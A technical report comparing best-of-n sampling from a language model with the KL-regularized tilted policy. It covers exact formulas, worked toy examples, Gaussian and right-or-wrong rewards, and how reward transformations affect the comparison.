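# Best-of-n sampling as an approximation to the KL-optimal tilted policy

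## The two policies and the question of how close they are

A language model answers a prompt by randomly drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Developers often want to shift that distribution towards responses that score well on some measure of quality. Two common methods are reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

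In theory, the tilted policy solves the penalized training problem exactly. Best-of-n is a much cruder method that was not derived from that problem, but its responses often look a lot like draws from the tilted policy. The question is how close the two distributions are.

### Basic terms

The *reference policy* π₀ is the model before alignment. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here an action is a whole response. For a fixed prompt, π₀(y) is the probability that the model produces response y, and the *reward* r(y) is a number that scores y. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments about which of two responses is better.

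The rank of a reward often matters more than its size. Let F(t) be the probability that a fresh draw from π₀ scores at most t. The *reward quantile* of a response is u = F(r(y)), so a response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of responses drawn from π₀. If ties have probability zero, u is uniform on [0, 1] when y comes from π₀, whatever the shape of the reward distribution.

The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) tells how far a new policy π has moved from π₀:

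KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log( π(y)/π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is natural, which makes the unit the nat. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. A policy that throws away the worse half of π₀'s probability and doubles the rest sits at log 2, about 0.69 nats. The order of the arguments matters, because the average runs under the first distribution.

To distinguish the definitions, suppose π₀ can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Their quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the expected reward under π₀ is 0.7.

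### The tilted policy

Write E_π[r] for the expected reward when responses come from π. The KL-regularized problem is to choose π so as to maximize

E_π[r] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀).

The number β > 0 is the tilt strength. A large β makes departures from π₀ cheap and a small β makes them expensive. (Much of the literature puts the letter β on the penalty instead, so that its β is 1/β in this notation.)

To solve the problem, define the tilted policy

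πᵦ(y) = π₀(y)·exp(β r(y)) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y)·exp(β r(y)),

and assume that Z is finite. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β)·log( πᵦ(y)/π₀(y) ) + (1/β)·log Z. Put this expression for r into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

E_π[r] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π‖πᵦ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only at π = πᵦ, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer. In the toy model with β = 1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

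The identity also implies that any policy's shortfall on the regularized objective is exactly 1/β times its KL divergence to πᵦ. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same relation for multi-step decision problems, and concludes that getting within ε of the best objective value is equivalent to approximating the ideal distribution to within a KL divergence of βε (in this report's notation).

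This interpretation of language-model training comes mainly from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or on several, if they tie), even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with π₀ as the prior and exp(β r) as the evidence. In their example, r(y) is the log probability that a text y is inoffensive and β = 1, so the tilted policy is π₀ conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

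Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Training with a KL penalty is one way to approximate the target. Another is to draw samples and filter them, as best-of-n does, although it was not designed to approximate this particular target.

#### A fixed budget instead of a penalty

An equivalent version of the problem is to maximize E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ Δ. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the solution is again a tilted policy, with β set so that KL(πᵦ‖π₀) = Δ.

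This determines β because KL(πᵦ‖π₀) is zero at β = 0 and rises continuously with β (its derivative is β times the variance of the reward under πᵦ). Each budget below a ceiling therefore corresponds to one tilt. With finitely many responses, the ceiling is log(1/p), where p is the total probability of the top-scoring responses under π₀, because a tilt can at most move all the probability onto them. In the toy model the ceiling is log 5, or 1.61 nats, and a larger budget doesn't raise the expected reward any further.

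Yang and colleagues limit the KL for each prompt separately, so each prompt in effect has its own β. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) instead limits the average KL over prompts, so all prompts share one β, and prompts whose responses differ more in reward account for more of that average.

The highest expected reward available at each KL divergence from π₀ is the *reward-KL frontier*, and the tilted policies trace it. To see why, write down the identity above for πᵦ and for any other policy π, and subtract:

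E_πᵦ[r] − E_π[r] = (1/β)·[ KL(πᵦ‖π₀) − KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π‖πᵦ) ].

If π's KL divergence from π₀ is no larger than πᵦ's, the sum in the brackets is non-negative, so π cannot have a higher expected reward than πᵦ. Best-of-n can therefore match the expected reward of a tilted policy with the same KL divergence from π₀, but cannot exceed it.

The height of the frontier depends on how often π₀ already produces very good responses. Mroueh shows that when the reward's tails under π₀ are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy's average reward can exceed π₀'s by more than √(2σ²·KL). Korbak and colleagues had listed a similar square-root relation, observed during training runs, among the facts their account did not yet explain. Mroueh's bound partly explains this relation, but an upper bound alone cannot show that trained models should follow the curve.

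### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses y₁, …, yₙ independently from π₀, computes their rewards r(y₁), …, r(yₙ), and returns the response with the highest reward. The *best-of-n policy* is the distribution of the returned response, and it equals π₀ when n = 1.

Two OpenAI papers made the method familiar in language modelling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, mainly to study what happens when one optimizes hard against a given score. They called the technique inefficient but simple. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used it to produce the final answers of a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering questions. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked first.

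Best-of-n is a crude method, but it did well enough there to deserve serious attention. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its answers without selection 68% of the time. For reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%. The comparison was uneven, though, because best-of-64 uses about 64 times as much computation on each answer. Nakano and colleagues point out that it also lets the model visit many more websites before an answer is chosen.

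Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n from π₀ is at most log n − (n−1)/n, with equality when rewards are continuous and without ties. In that case the selected response's reward quantile is the largest of n uniform draws, with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the formula is the KL divergence of that density from the uniform one. It equals 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. When a few responses carry much of the probability, the true KL divergence can be far lower than the formula. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other, where the KL divergence never exceeds log 2 while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

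### Why the comparison matters

Best-of-n requires only samples and scores, whereas the tilted policy also requires Z, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of length 100. Generating the response token by token does not avoid the problem, because the correct probability for the next token depends on the average of exp(β r) over all possible continuations. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, therefore treat the tilted policy as a target to approximate with draws from π₀. If best-of-n is already a good approximation, it achieves most of what penalized training is meant to achieve, without any training.

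A trained model, like best-of-n, only approximates the tilted policy. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with policies trained by PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm). At the same average reward, human labelers judged the two about equally good, but the PPO policies were farther from the starting model in KL. The paper computed best-of-n's KL from the formula above, which can only overstate it, so the true difference was at least as large. Since the tilted policies do at least as well as best-of-n at every KL, the PPO policies must have fallen short of the frontier by at least that margin. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with just stopping training at a chosen KL, and doubts that the formal Bayesian result covers stopping early. The mathematics mostly concerns the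 tilted policy and best-of-n, rather than the model trained to approximate the tilted policy.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Each β gives a different tilted policy, so β has to be chosen before we can ask how close best-of-16 is to the tilted policy. Almost any policy looks bad on reward next to one that has moved much farther from π₀, so the fair comparison is at equal KL. To make it, we measure the best-of-n policy's KL divergence from π₀ and find the β whose tilted policy has the same divergence.

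KL is reasonable to hold fixed for two reasons. Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept the abilities it had before alignment. Stiennon and colleagues wanted their summaries to stay close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because its scores are less reliable on other text. Both reasons apply whether training or selection caused the divergence.

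In the toy model, best-of-2 returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.25. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and it returns B with the remaining probability of 0.39.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.11 | 0.141 |
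| Tilted, β = 0.648 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 0.141 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.323 |

At equal KL from π₀, best-of-2 earns only about 0.02 less reward than the tilted policy, while the gain over π₀ is about 0.4. The gap is considerably larger against the tilted policy with β = 1, but that policy's KL from π₀ is more than twice that of best-of-2. Even at equal KL, the two distributions differ visibly, with best-of-2 putting more probability on the middling response B than the tilted policy does.

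Equal KL also ties together two things that "close" might mean. When KL(π‖π₀) = KL(πᵦ‖π₀), two terms in the frontier identity cancel and leave

KL(π‖πᵦ) = β·( E_πᵦ[r] − E_π[r] ).

The divergence between the policies is the reward shortfall times β. In the toy model this is 0.648 × 0.018, or about 0.012 nats. Yang and colleagues prove the inequality version: if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the best, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most βε. Provided β is not large, such a policy must therefore be close to the tilted policy when ε is small. When β is large, and the tilt therefore strong, a policy can lose little reward and still differ considerably in which responses it produces.

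Matching the two policies by KL takes some care in practice, because the exact KL of best-of-n is hard to compute for a real model and researchers tend to use log n − (n−1)/n instead. When this formula overstates the KL, best-of-n is compared with a tilted policy that has moved farther, and so looks worse than it is. Another convention sets n = exp(Δ) for a budget of Δ nats, as Yang and colleagues do in proving that the two methods become equivalent for long sequences. With Δ = 3, this gives n ≈ 20, and best-of-20 moves at most 2.05 nats. The difference of about one nat hardly matters when the budget grows with the length of the text, but at n = 20 it is almost a third of the budget.

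## Exact formulas for the two policies and the cases where they coincide

Both policies multiply each response's probability under π₀ by a weight. For the tilted policy, the weight is exp(β r(y))/Z, so it depends on the size of the reward. For the best-of-n policy, written Bₙ, the weight depends only on how the response ranks among the responses π₀ can produce. The two policies are identical when these weights are equal for every response.

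### The best-of-n weight

Suppose first that rewards are continuous, so that two draws from π₀ never tie. For best-of-n to return y, one draw must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, and each of the others scores below r(y) with probability F(r(y)). Multiplying these together gives the density

Bₙ(y) = n·F(r(y))ⁿ⁻¹·π₀(y).

With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely as under π₀, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

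Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this density to place both policies in one class of reward-weighted models. A policy belongs to the class if it is proportional to f(r(y))·π₀(y) for some non-decreasing function f, which may differ from prompt to prompt. An exponential f gives the tilted policy, and f = Fⁿ⁻¹ gives best-of-n, so we can compare the two policies by comparing two functions of the reward. The exponential is the same for every prompt (apart from the constant Z), while F depends on the prompt and on π₀. Under best-of-n, a response with reward 3 might therefore get a large weight on a prompt where the model usually scores 1, and almost none where it usually scores 5.

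#### Discrete responses

Real responses are strings of tokens, so the same one can come up twice among the n draws. Write F(y) for the probability that a fresh draw scores at most r(y), and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly less. If all responses have different rewards, then

Bₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues prove this by lining up the responses from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability under π₀. The segment for y runs from F⁻(y) to F(y). Drawing from π₀ is then the same as picking a uniform random point and taking the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n takes the response whose segment contains the largest of n such points. The largest point falls below t with probability tⁿ, which gives the formula. In the toy model with responses A, B and C, the segments end at 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and squaring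 these numbers and taking differences gives the best-of-2 probabilities in the earlier table.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, factor the same expression as

Bₙ(y) = π₀(y)·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹·[ 1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹ ], with q = F⁻(y)/F(y).

The bracket corrects for repeated draws and lies between 1 and n. It equals 1 for the worst response, which best-of-n returns only if all n draws produce it. For a good response that π₀ rarely produces, q is almost 1 and the bracket is almost n, so the expression nearly reduces to the continuous formula.

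For long responses, the continuous formula is usually very accurate. Gui and colleagues bound its error in the KL divergence from π₀. For best-of-n, the bound is n(n−1)·Σ π₀(y)², where the sum is the probability that two independent draws from π₀ are the same response. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 16 is at most 0.00024 nats. For a one-word answer, where repeats are common, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

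#### Ties

Different responses can also have the same reward. The probability that best-of-n returns some response with reward r(y) is still F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, but how it divides that probability among the tied responses depends on the tie-breaking rule. If it picks at random among the tied draws, each response gets a share in proportion to π₀, and the weight becomes

Bₙ(y)/π₀(y) = ( F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ ) / ( F(y) − F⁻(y) ).

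*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves this by counting how many of the other draws tie with y. Code that returns the first of several equal maxima has the same effect as choosing among them at random, because the order of the draws is independent of their content.

*BOND* and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) instead break ties by a fixed order on strings, such as alphabetical order, so the formula for distinct rewards applies unchanged. However, this is a poor choice for comparisons with the tilted policy. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of tied responses by the same factor, which preserves their relative probabilities under π₀. Random tie-breaking also preserves them, but a fixed order shifts probability towards strings later in the order, which increases the KL divergence from π₀ without increasing the expected reward.

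Ties are common in practice. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) collected pools of 960 rewards per prompt, stored in a 16-bit number format, and found that only 6–40% of the values in a pool were distinct on average. This rounding probably has little effect on the continuous formula's accuracy when n is moderate. Six percent of 960 is about 58 values, and if 58 values were equally likely, the KL divergence of best-of-16 would be only about 0.003 nats below what the continuous formula gives. The continuous formula can be badly off when a grader marks answers only right or wrong, because there are then just two reward values.

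### Both weights on the quantile scale

For continuous rewards, the reward quantile u is uniform under π₀, and both policies become densities on the interval from 0 to 1. Write r(u) for the reward at quantile u. Then

- best-of-n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and
- the tilted policy has density exp(β r(u))/Z, where Z is the integral of exp(β r(u)) over u.

The first density is the same for every model, prompt and reward function. As *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes, its derivation uses only the ranking of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves best-of-n unchanged. The same transformation generally changes the tilted policy.

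The logarithm of the best-of-n density is log n + (n−1)·log u. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, so the log-density averages log n − (n−1)/n, which is the KL formula given earlier.

The largest differences are at the two ends of the scale. At the top, best-of-n's weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. This ceiling also holds for discrete and tied rewards, because best-of-n can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance that y appears among n draws is at most n·π₀(y). The tilted policy's weight, however, grows without limit as u approaches 1 if rewards have no upper bound. Suppose a model has one chance in a million of writing a response with reward 20, and everything else it writes scores about 0. With β = 1, the tilted policy returns that response more than 99% of the time, because exp(20) is about 485 million. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million.

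The best-of-n density falls to zero as u does, whatever the rewards are, while the tilted density stays positive if rewards have a lower bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 10, the tilted policy returns a response from the worst tenth of π₀ with probability at least 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. For best-of-16, the probability is 10⁻¹⁶. So best-of-n is very good at avoiding bad responses, but there is a limit to how strongly it can favour exceptional ones.

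#### Gaussian rewards

Suppose the reward under π₀ is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Tilting multiplies the density at reward t by exp(βt), and completing the square in the exponent gives

βt − (t − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(t − μ − βσ²)²/(2σ²) + constant.

This is a normal density with mean μ + βσ² and variance σ², so tilting shifts the reward distribution up by βσ² without changing its shape. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original is β²σ²/2.

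Best-of-n also raises the mean, but it narrows the distribution. The best of 2 draws averages 0.56σ above μ, with a standard deviation of 0.83σ. For 10 draws the figures are 1.54σ and 0.59σ, and for 100 draws they are 2.51σ and 0.43σ.

Comparing best-of-10 with the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, 1.40 nats, shows what the narrowing does. The tilted policy has β = 1.67/σ and a mean reward 1.67σ above μ. It gives 30% of its responses a reward more than 2.21σ above μ, the point beyond which its weight exceeds 10, while best-of-10 does so for only 13%. But the tilted policy scores below π₀'s average on 4.7% of responses, compared with 0.1% for best-of-10. Someone who cares about reliability might well prefer best-of-10 even though its average reward is a little lower, but the KL-regularized objective depends on reward only through its average.

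### When the two policies are identical

The logarithm of the tilted weight is β r(y) − log Z, a straight line in the reward. Best-of-n therefore equals a tilted policy exactly when the logarithm of its weight is a straight line in the reward with positive slope, and β is that slope.

#### Continuous rewards

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out which continuous reward distributions pass this test. For n ≥ 2, best-of-n and a tilted policy coincide if and only if, for some β > 0 and some number b,

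F(l) = exp( β(l − b)/(n − 1) ) for l ≤ b, and F(l) = 1 for l > b.

To prove that the condition is necessary, set the weights equal:

n·F(l)ⁿ⁻¹ = exp(βl)/Z.

Dividing by n and taking the (n−1)-th root gives F(l) = exp(β(l − b)/(n − 1)), with b = (1/β)·log(nZ), at every reward level l that π₀ can produce. The exponential reaches 1 at l = b, so b is the maximum reward. There is no minimum reward, because a continuous F would be zero there and the exponential is positive at every finite l. The range of rewards also has no gaps, because F would be constant across a gap and the exponential is strictly increasing.

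To prove that the condition is sufficient, compute Z for this F. The density of the reward is c·exp(c(l − b)) with c = β/(n−1), and integrating it against exp(βl) gives

Z = exp(βb)·c/(c + β) = exp(βb)/n.

The tilted weight is then n·exp(β(l − b)), which is exactly n·F(l)ⁿ⁻¹.

For the two policies to coincide, rewards must have a ceiling b, and the amount by which a response falls short of b must follow an exponential distribution with rate c. Best-of-n keeps the response with the smallest shortfall, and the smallest of n independent exponential variables with rate c is also exponential, with rate nc. Tilting by β also keeps the shortfall exponential and raises its rate to c + β. The two policies agree when c + β = nc, or β = (n−1)c.

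If a reward distribution makes best-of-n equal to a tilted policy for one n ≥ 2, it therefore does so for every n. When the shortfall from the maximum reward is exponential with rate c, best-of-n is the tilted policy with β = (n − 1)c, so every best-of-n policy lies on the reward-KL frontier.

In Korbak and colleagues' example of an offensiveness filter, r(y) is the log probability that y is inoffensive, so the ceiling is 0. If this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under π₀, the shortfall is exponential with rate 1, and best-of-2 is the tilted policy with β = 1. Drawing two texts and keeping the one more likely to be inoffensive is then exactly the same as conditioning the model on being inoffensive.

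Most rewards are not distributed this way. The theorem excludes normal rewards, which have no upper limit, and every continuous reward with a lower limit. It is mainly useful for identifying the kind of reward distribution that favours best-of-n, which has a hard upper limit and a long tail of bad responses. Sessa and colleagues do essentially the same calculation in reverse, choosing a reward for which best-of-n is the tilted policy. For any continuous reward r, the transformed reward log F(r(y)) has this property, with β = n − 1.

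Balasundaram and Rameshwar also check how much the equality suffers when there are finitely many responses. They take d equally likely responses, at y = 1/d, 2/d, …, 1, and give them the rewards b + ((n−1)/β)·log y, which would produce exact equality if y were continuous. For n ≥ 4 they find

KL(Bₙ‖πᵦ) = n/(8(n−2)d²) + terms of order 1/d³.

With n = 10 and d = 100, the leading term is about 0.000016 nats. The lowest reward is finite in this example, so the two policies can be nearly identical even when the theorem's condition fails in the extreme tail.

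#### Right-or-wrong rewards

In the simplest discrete model, the two policies are always exactly equal. This contradicts Balasundaram and Rameshwar's conclusion from their theorem that exact equality for single-token responses occurs only in the continuous case. The theorem assumes that independent draws almost surely have different rewards. No discrete model meets that assumption, because the same response can be drawn twice, so discrete models need a separate check.

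Let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability that π₀ answers correctly. There are only two reward levels, and a straight line passes through any two points, so best-of-n passes the test whatever p and n are. (Ties must be broken at random, so that π₀'s proportions survive among the right answers and among the wrong ones.)

The matching β is easy to find. Best-of-n fails only if all n draws are wrong, so its success rate is

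s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Tilting multiplies the odds of success, p/(1−p), by exp(β). Setting the new odds equal to s/(1−s) and solving for β gives

β = log[ s/(1−s) ] − log[ p/(1−p) ].

For p = 0.2 and n = 4, the success rate is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904. The odds go from 0.25 to 1.441, a factor of 5.77, so β is about 1.75. The KL divergence from π₀ is

0.5904·log(0.5904/0.2) + 0.4096·log(0.4096/0.8) ≈ 0.365 nats,

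whereas the continuous formula gives log 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.636. The same calculation for other values of n, still with p = 0.2, gives:

| n | Success rate | Matching β | KL from π₀ (nats) | Continuous formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.81 | 0.069 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 1.75 | 0.365 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.972 | 4.93 | 1.442 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.9999994 | 15.67 | 1.609 | 3.175 |

The KL divergence levels off at the ceiling of log(1/p) given earlier, which here is log 5, or 1.609 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that tilted policies approach this ceiling only as β goes to infinity. Their limit is π₀ with all the wrong answers filtered out. Best-of-n has practically reached that limit by n = 64, and further draws change almost nothing.

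In this example, breaking ties by a fixed order can add 0.271 nats of KL divergence without changing the success rate of 0.5904. If π₀ spreads its probability over a very large number of rare strings, a fixed order on them acts like a continuous reward, and best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats from π₀. The extra divergence comes entirely from favouring strings that come late in the order.

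#### Three or more reward levels

With three reward levels, the two policies are exactly equal only by coincidence. In the toy model, best-of-2 multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 0.5, 1.3 and 1.8. The logarithms of these weights rise by 0.96 from A to B and by 0.33 from B to C, while the reward rises by 1 each time. A tilted policy's log weights would rise equally at both steps, so none equals best-of-2. If B's reward were 0.96 and C's were 1.28, the log weights would rise by the same amount as the reward at each step, and best-of-2 would be the tilted policy with β = 1.

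*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a harsher example, with three responses of probability 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Most of the possible gain in reward comes from moving from the second response to the third, which π₀ rarely produces. The logarithm of the best-of-2 weight, as a function of reward, has a slope of about 5.5 between the first two responses and only 0.2 between the last two, whereas a tilted policy would have the same slope over both intervals. Best-of-2 therefore mainly makes the worst response less likely and barely favours the best response over the middle one. In the paper's plot, best-of-n stays well away from the frontier until n is around 50. By then it returns the top response 92% of the time, so it can differ only slightly from a strongly tilted policy.

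### How the reward gap determines the KL gap

When the policies differ, the shortfall in average reward determines the KL divergence between them. The frontier identity from the previous section, which is also the main step in the proof of the bound by Yang and colleagues, gives for best-of-n at equal KL from π₀

KL(Bₙ‖πᵦ) = β·( E_πᵦ[r] − E_Bₙ[r] ).

For normal rewards and n = 10, for example, β is 1.67/σ and the tilted policy's average reward is 0.136σ higher than best-of-n's, so the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.228 nats.

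The frontier identity has another use. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it in a more general form and applies it to policies with equal average reward. In that case the reward term vanishes, and

KL(Bₙ‖πᵦ) = KL(Bₙ‖π₀) − KL(πᵦ‖π₀).

The distance between the policies is now the extra KL that best-of-n needs to reach the same average reward. Dymetman also shows that, for a given policy π, KL(π‖πᵦ) is smallest when the tilted policy πᵦ has the same average reward as π. Matching on reward therefore gives a smaller distance than matching on KL, though the difference is small in these examples. The distance is 0.219 nats instead of 0.228 for normal rewards with n = 10, and 0.0114 instead of 0.0116 for best-of-2 in the toy model.

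Using the true KL divergence of best-of-n does make a difference. Take the right-or-wrong example again, with p = 0.2 and n = 4, and suppose someone matches the policies using the continuous formula's 0.636 nats. The tilted policy at that KL has β = 2.35 and a success rate of 0.723, so best-of-4, at 0.590, seems to fall 13 percentage points short of the frontier. The identity would then give a divergence of 0.31 nats between the policies. Their actual divergence is 0.04 nats, all of it due to choosing the wrong β, since best-of-4 is exactly the tilted policy with β = 1.75.

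## What happens when the reward is rescaled or transformed

A reward model's scores have no natural unit. Multiplying them by ten or taking their logarithm preserves the ranking of responses but changes the gaps between scores. These changes don't affect best-of-n, but they usually change the tilted policy, so the distance between the two policies depends partly on how the reward is expressed.

### Best-of-n depends only on the ranking

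Suppose we replace each reward r(y) with g(r(y)), where g is strictly increasing. Then g(r(y′)) ≤ g(r(y)) exactly when r(y′) ≤ r(y), and the same holds for strict inequalities. The probability F(y) that a fresh draw from π₀ scores no higher than y is therefore unchanged, and so is the probability F⁻(y) that it scores strictly lower. Since the best-of-n probabilities depend only on n, π₀, F and F⁻, the best-of-n policy stays the same.

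The proof treats each prompt separately, so g can differ between prompts. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) proves the same invariance for a version of the quantile that counts ties as half. However, g must be strictly increasing. Capping all rewards at some level, for example, creates ties among the responses above the cap, and best-of-n then has to choose among them at random.

### The tilted policy absorbs only shifts and changes of scale

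Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the weights exp(β r(y)) and the normalizer Z by exp(βc), so the tilted policy is unchanged. Multiplying every reward by a > 0 turns exp(β r(y)) into exp(aβ r(y)), so tilting with the new reward at β/a gives the same policy as tilting with the old one at β. Neither change affects the set of policies obtained by varying β.

Every other transformation does. Suppose that tilting g(r) by some β′ > 0 gives the same policy as tilting r by some β > 0. The two log weights must then agree for every response:

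β′·g(r(y)) − log Z′ = β·r(y) − log Z.

Solving for g gives g(r) = (β/β′)·r + constant, a straight line through all the reward values that π₀ can produce. So if g is not a straight line on those values, the tilted policies for r and for g(r) have nothing in common except π₀ itself, at β = 0. (With right-or-wrong rewards there are only two values, so every increasing g is a straight line on them and the problem never arises.)

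Each way of spacing the rewards gives a different set of tilted policies, and a single best-of-n policy cannot be close to all of them.

### One best-of-n policy, two reward functions

The three-response example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, shows how large the effect can be. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.425 nats from π₀. Now raise the middle reward from 0.164 to 0.7, which keeps the order the same, and find the tilted policy at 0.425 nats in both cases:

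| Middle reward | Policy | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.185 | 0.239 |
| 0.164 | Tilted, β = 2.98 | 0.466 | 0.193 | 0.340 | 0.318 |
| 0.7 | Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.185 | 0.506 |
| 0.7 | Tilted, β = 2.64 | 0.314 | 0.510 | 0.175 | 0.506 |

With the original rewards, the average reward under π₀ is 0.086, so best-of-4 achieves about 66% of the improvement possible at its KL divergence from π₀. The divergence between best-of-4 and the tilted policy is 0.24 nats. With the middle reward at 0.7, the expected reward of best-of-4 is only 0.0002 below that of the tilted policy, and the divergence between the two policies is 0.0005 nats.

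The loss in the first case comes from the middle response. It ranks second, ahead of 75% of what π₀ produces, and best-of-4 returns it about half the time because it selects only by rank. But its reward is barely higher than the worst response's. The tilted policy takes probability from the worst response and gives practically all of it to the best, leaving the middle response slightly less likely than under π₀.

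Best-of-4 is exactly a tilted policy, with β = 2.70, when the middle response's reward is 0.673, because the log weights are then linear in the reward. A reward of 0.7 is close to this value, and 0.164 is far from it. If we hold the KL divergence at 0.425 nats and move the middle reward from just above the worst to just below the best, the tilted policy's probability for the middle response goes from about 0.14 to about 0.55. Best-of-4 gives it 0.498 throughout.

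No rule based only on ranks can avoid this. The two tilted policies in the table assign the middle response probabilities that differ by 0.32. A policy that ignores the spacing between rewards must assign it the same probability in both cases, so that probability is off by at least 0.16 in one of them.

By direct calculation, best-of-n obtains 83% of the available improvement at n = 16 and 99% at n = 50, which is about where the paper's plot shows it nearing the frontier. As n grows, the two policies can differ less, even though best-of-n still does not use the spacing between rewards.

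### The reward for which best-of-n is the tilted policy

As mentioned earlier, best-of-n is the tilted policy for the reward log F(r(y)) with β = n − 1, provided that rewards are continuous. To verify this, note that the weight is

exp( (n−1)·log F(r(y)) ) = F(r(y))ⁿ⁻¹,

and because F(r(y)) is uniform under π₀, Z is the integral of uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/n. The tilted policy is n·F(r(y))ⁿ⁻¹·π₀(y), exactly the best-of-n density.

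For discrete responses without tied rewards, Sessa and colleagues add a correction to the reward,

(1/(n−1))·log[ 1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹ ], with q = F⁻(y)/F(y),

which lies between 0 and log n/(n−1). The upper limit is 0.69 for n = 2 and 0.18 for n = 16. When every response is rare, the correction is nearly the same for all but the very worst responses, and the tilted policy ignores a constant shift. When some responses are common, the correction varies between responses and also with n, so best-of-2 and best-of-16 are generally optimal for slightly different rewards.

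*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* reaches the same structure from the other direction, by asking which policy is closest to best-of-n. In the continuous case, writing out the divergence gives

KL(π‖Bₙ) = KL(π‖π₀) − (n−1)·E_π[log F] − log n.

Minimizing KL(π‖Bₙ) is the same as maximizing E_π[log F] − KL(π‖π₀)/(n−1), which is the KL-regularized problem with log F as the reward. For discrete responses, the paper proves that −KL(π‖Bₙ) is at least (n−1)·E_π[log F⁻] − KL(π‖π₀). This bound uses log F⁻ as the reward, which is minus infinity for the worst response because F⁻ = 0 there. The policy that maximizes the bound therefore never returns that response, whereas best-of-n returns it with the small probability π₀(y)ⁿ.

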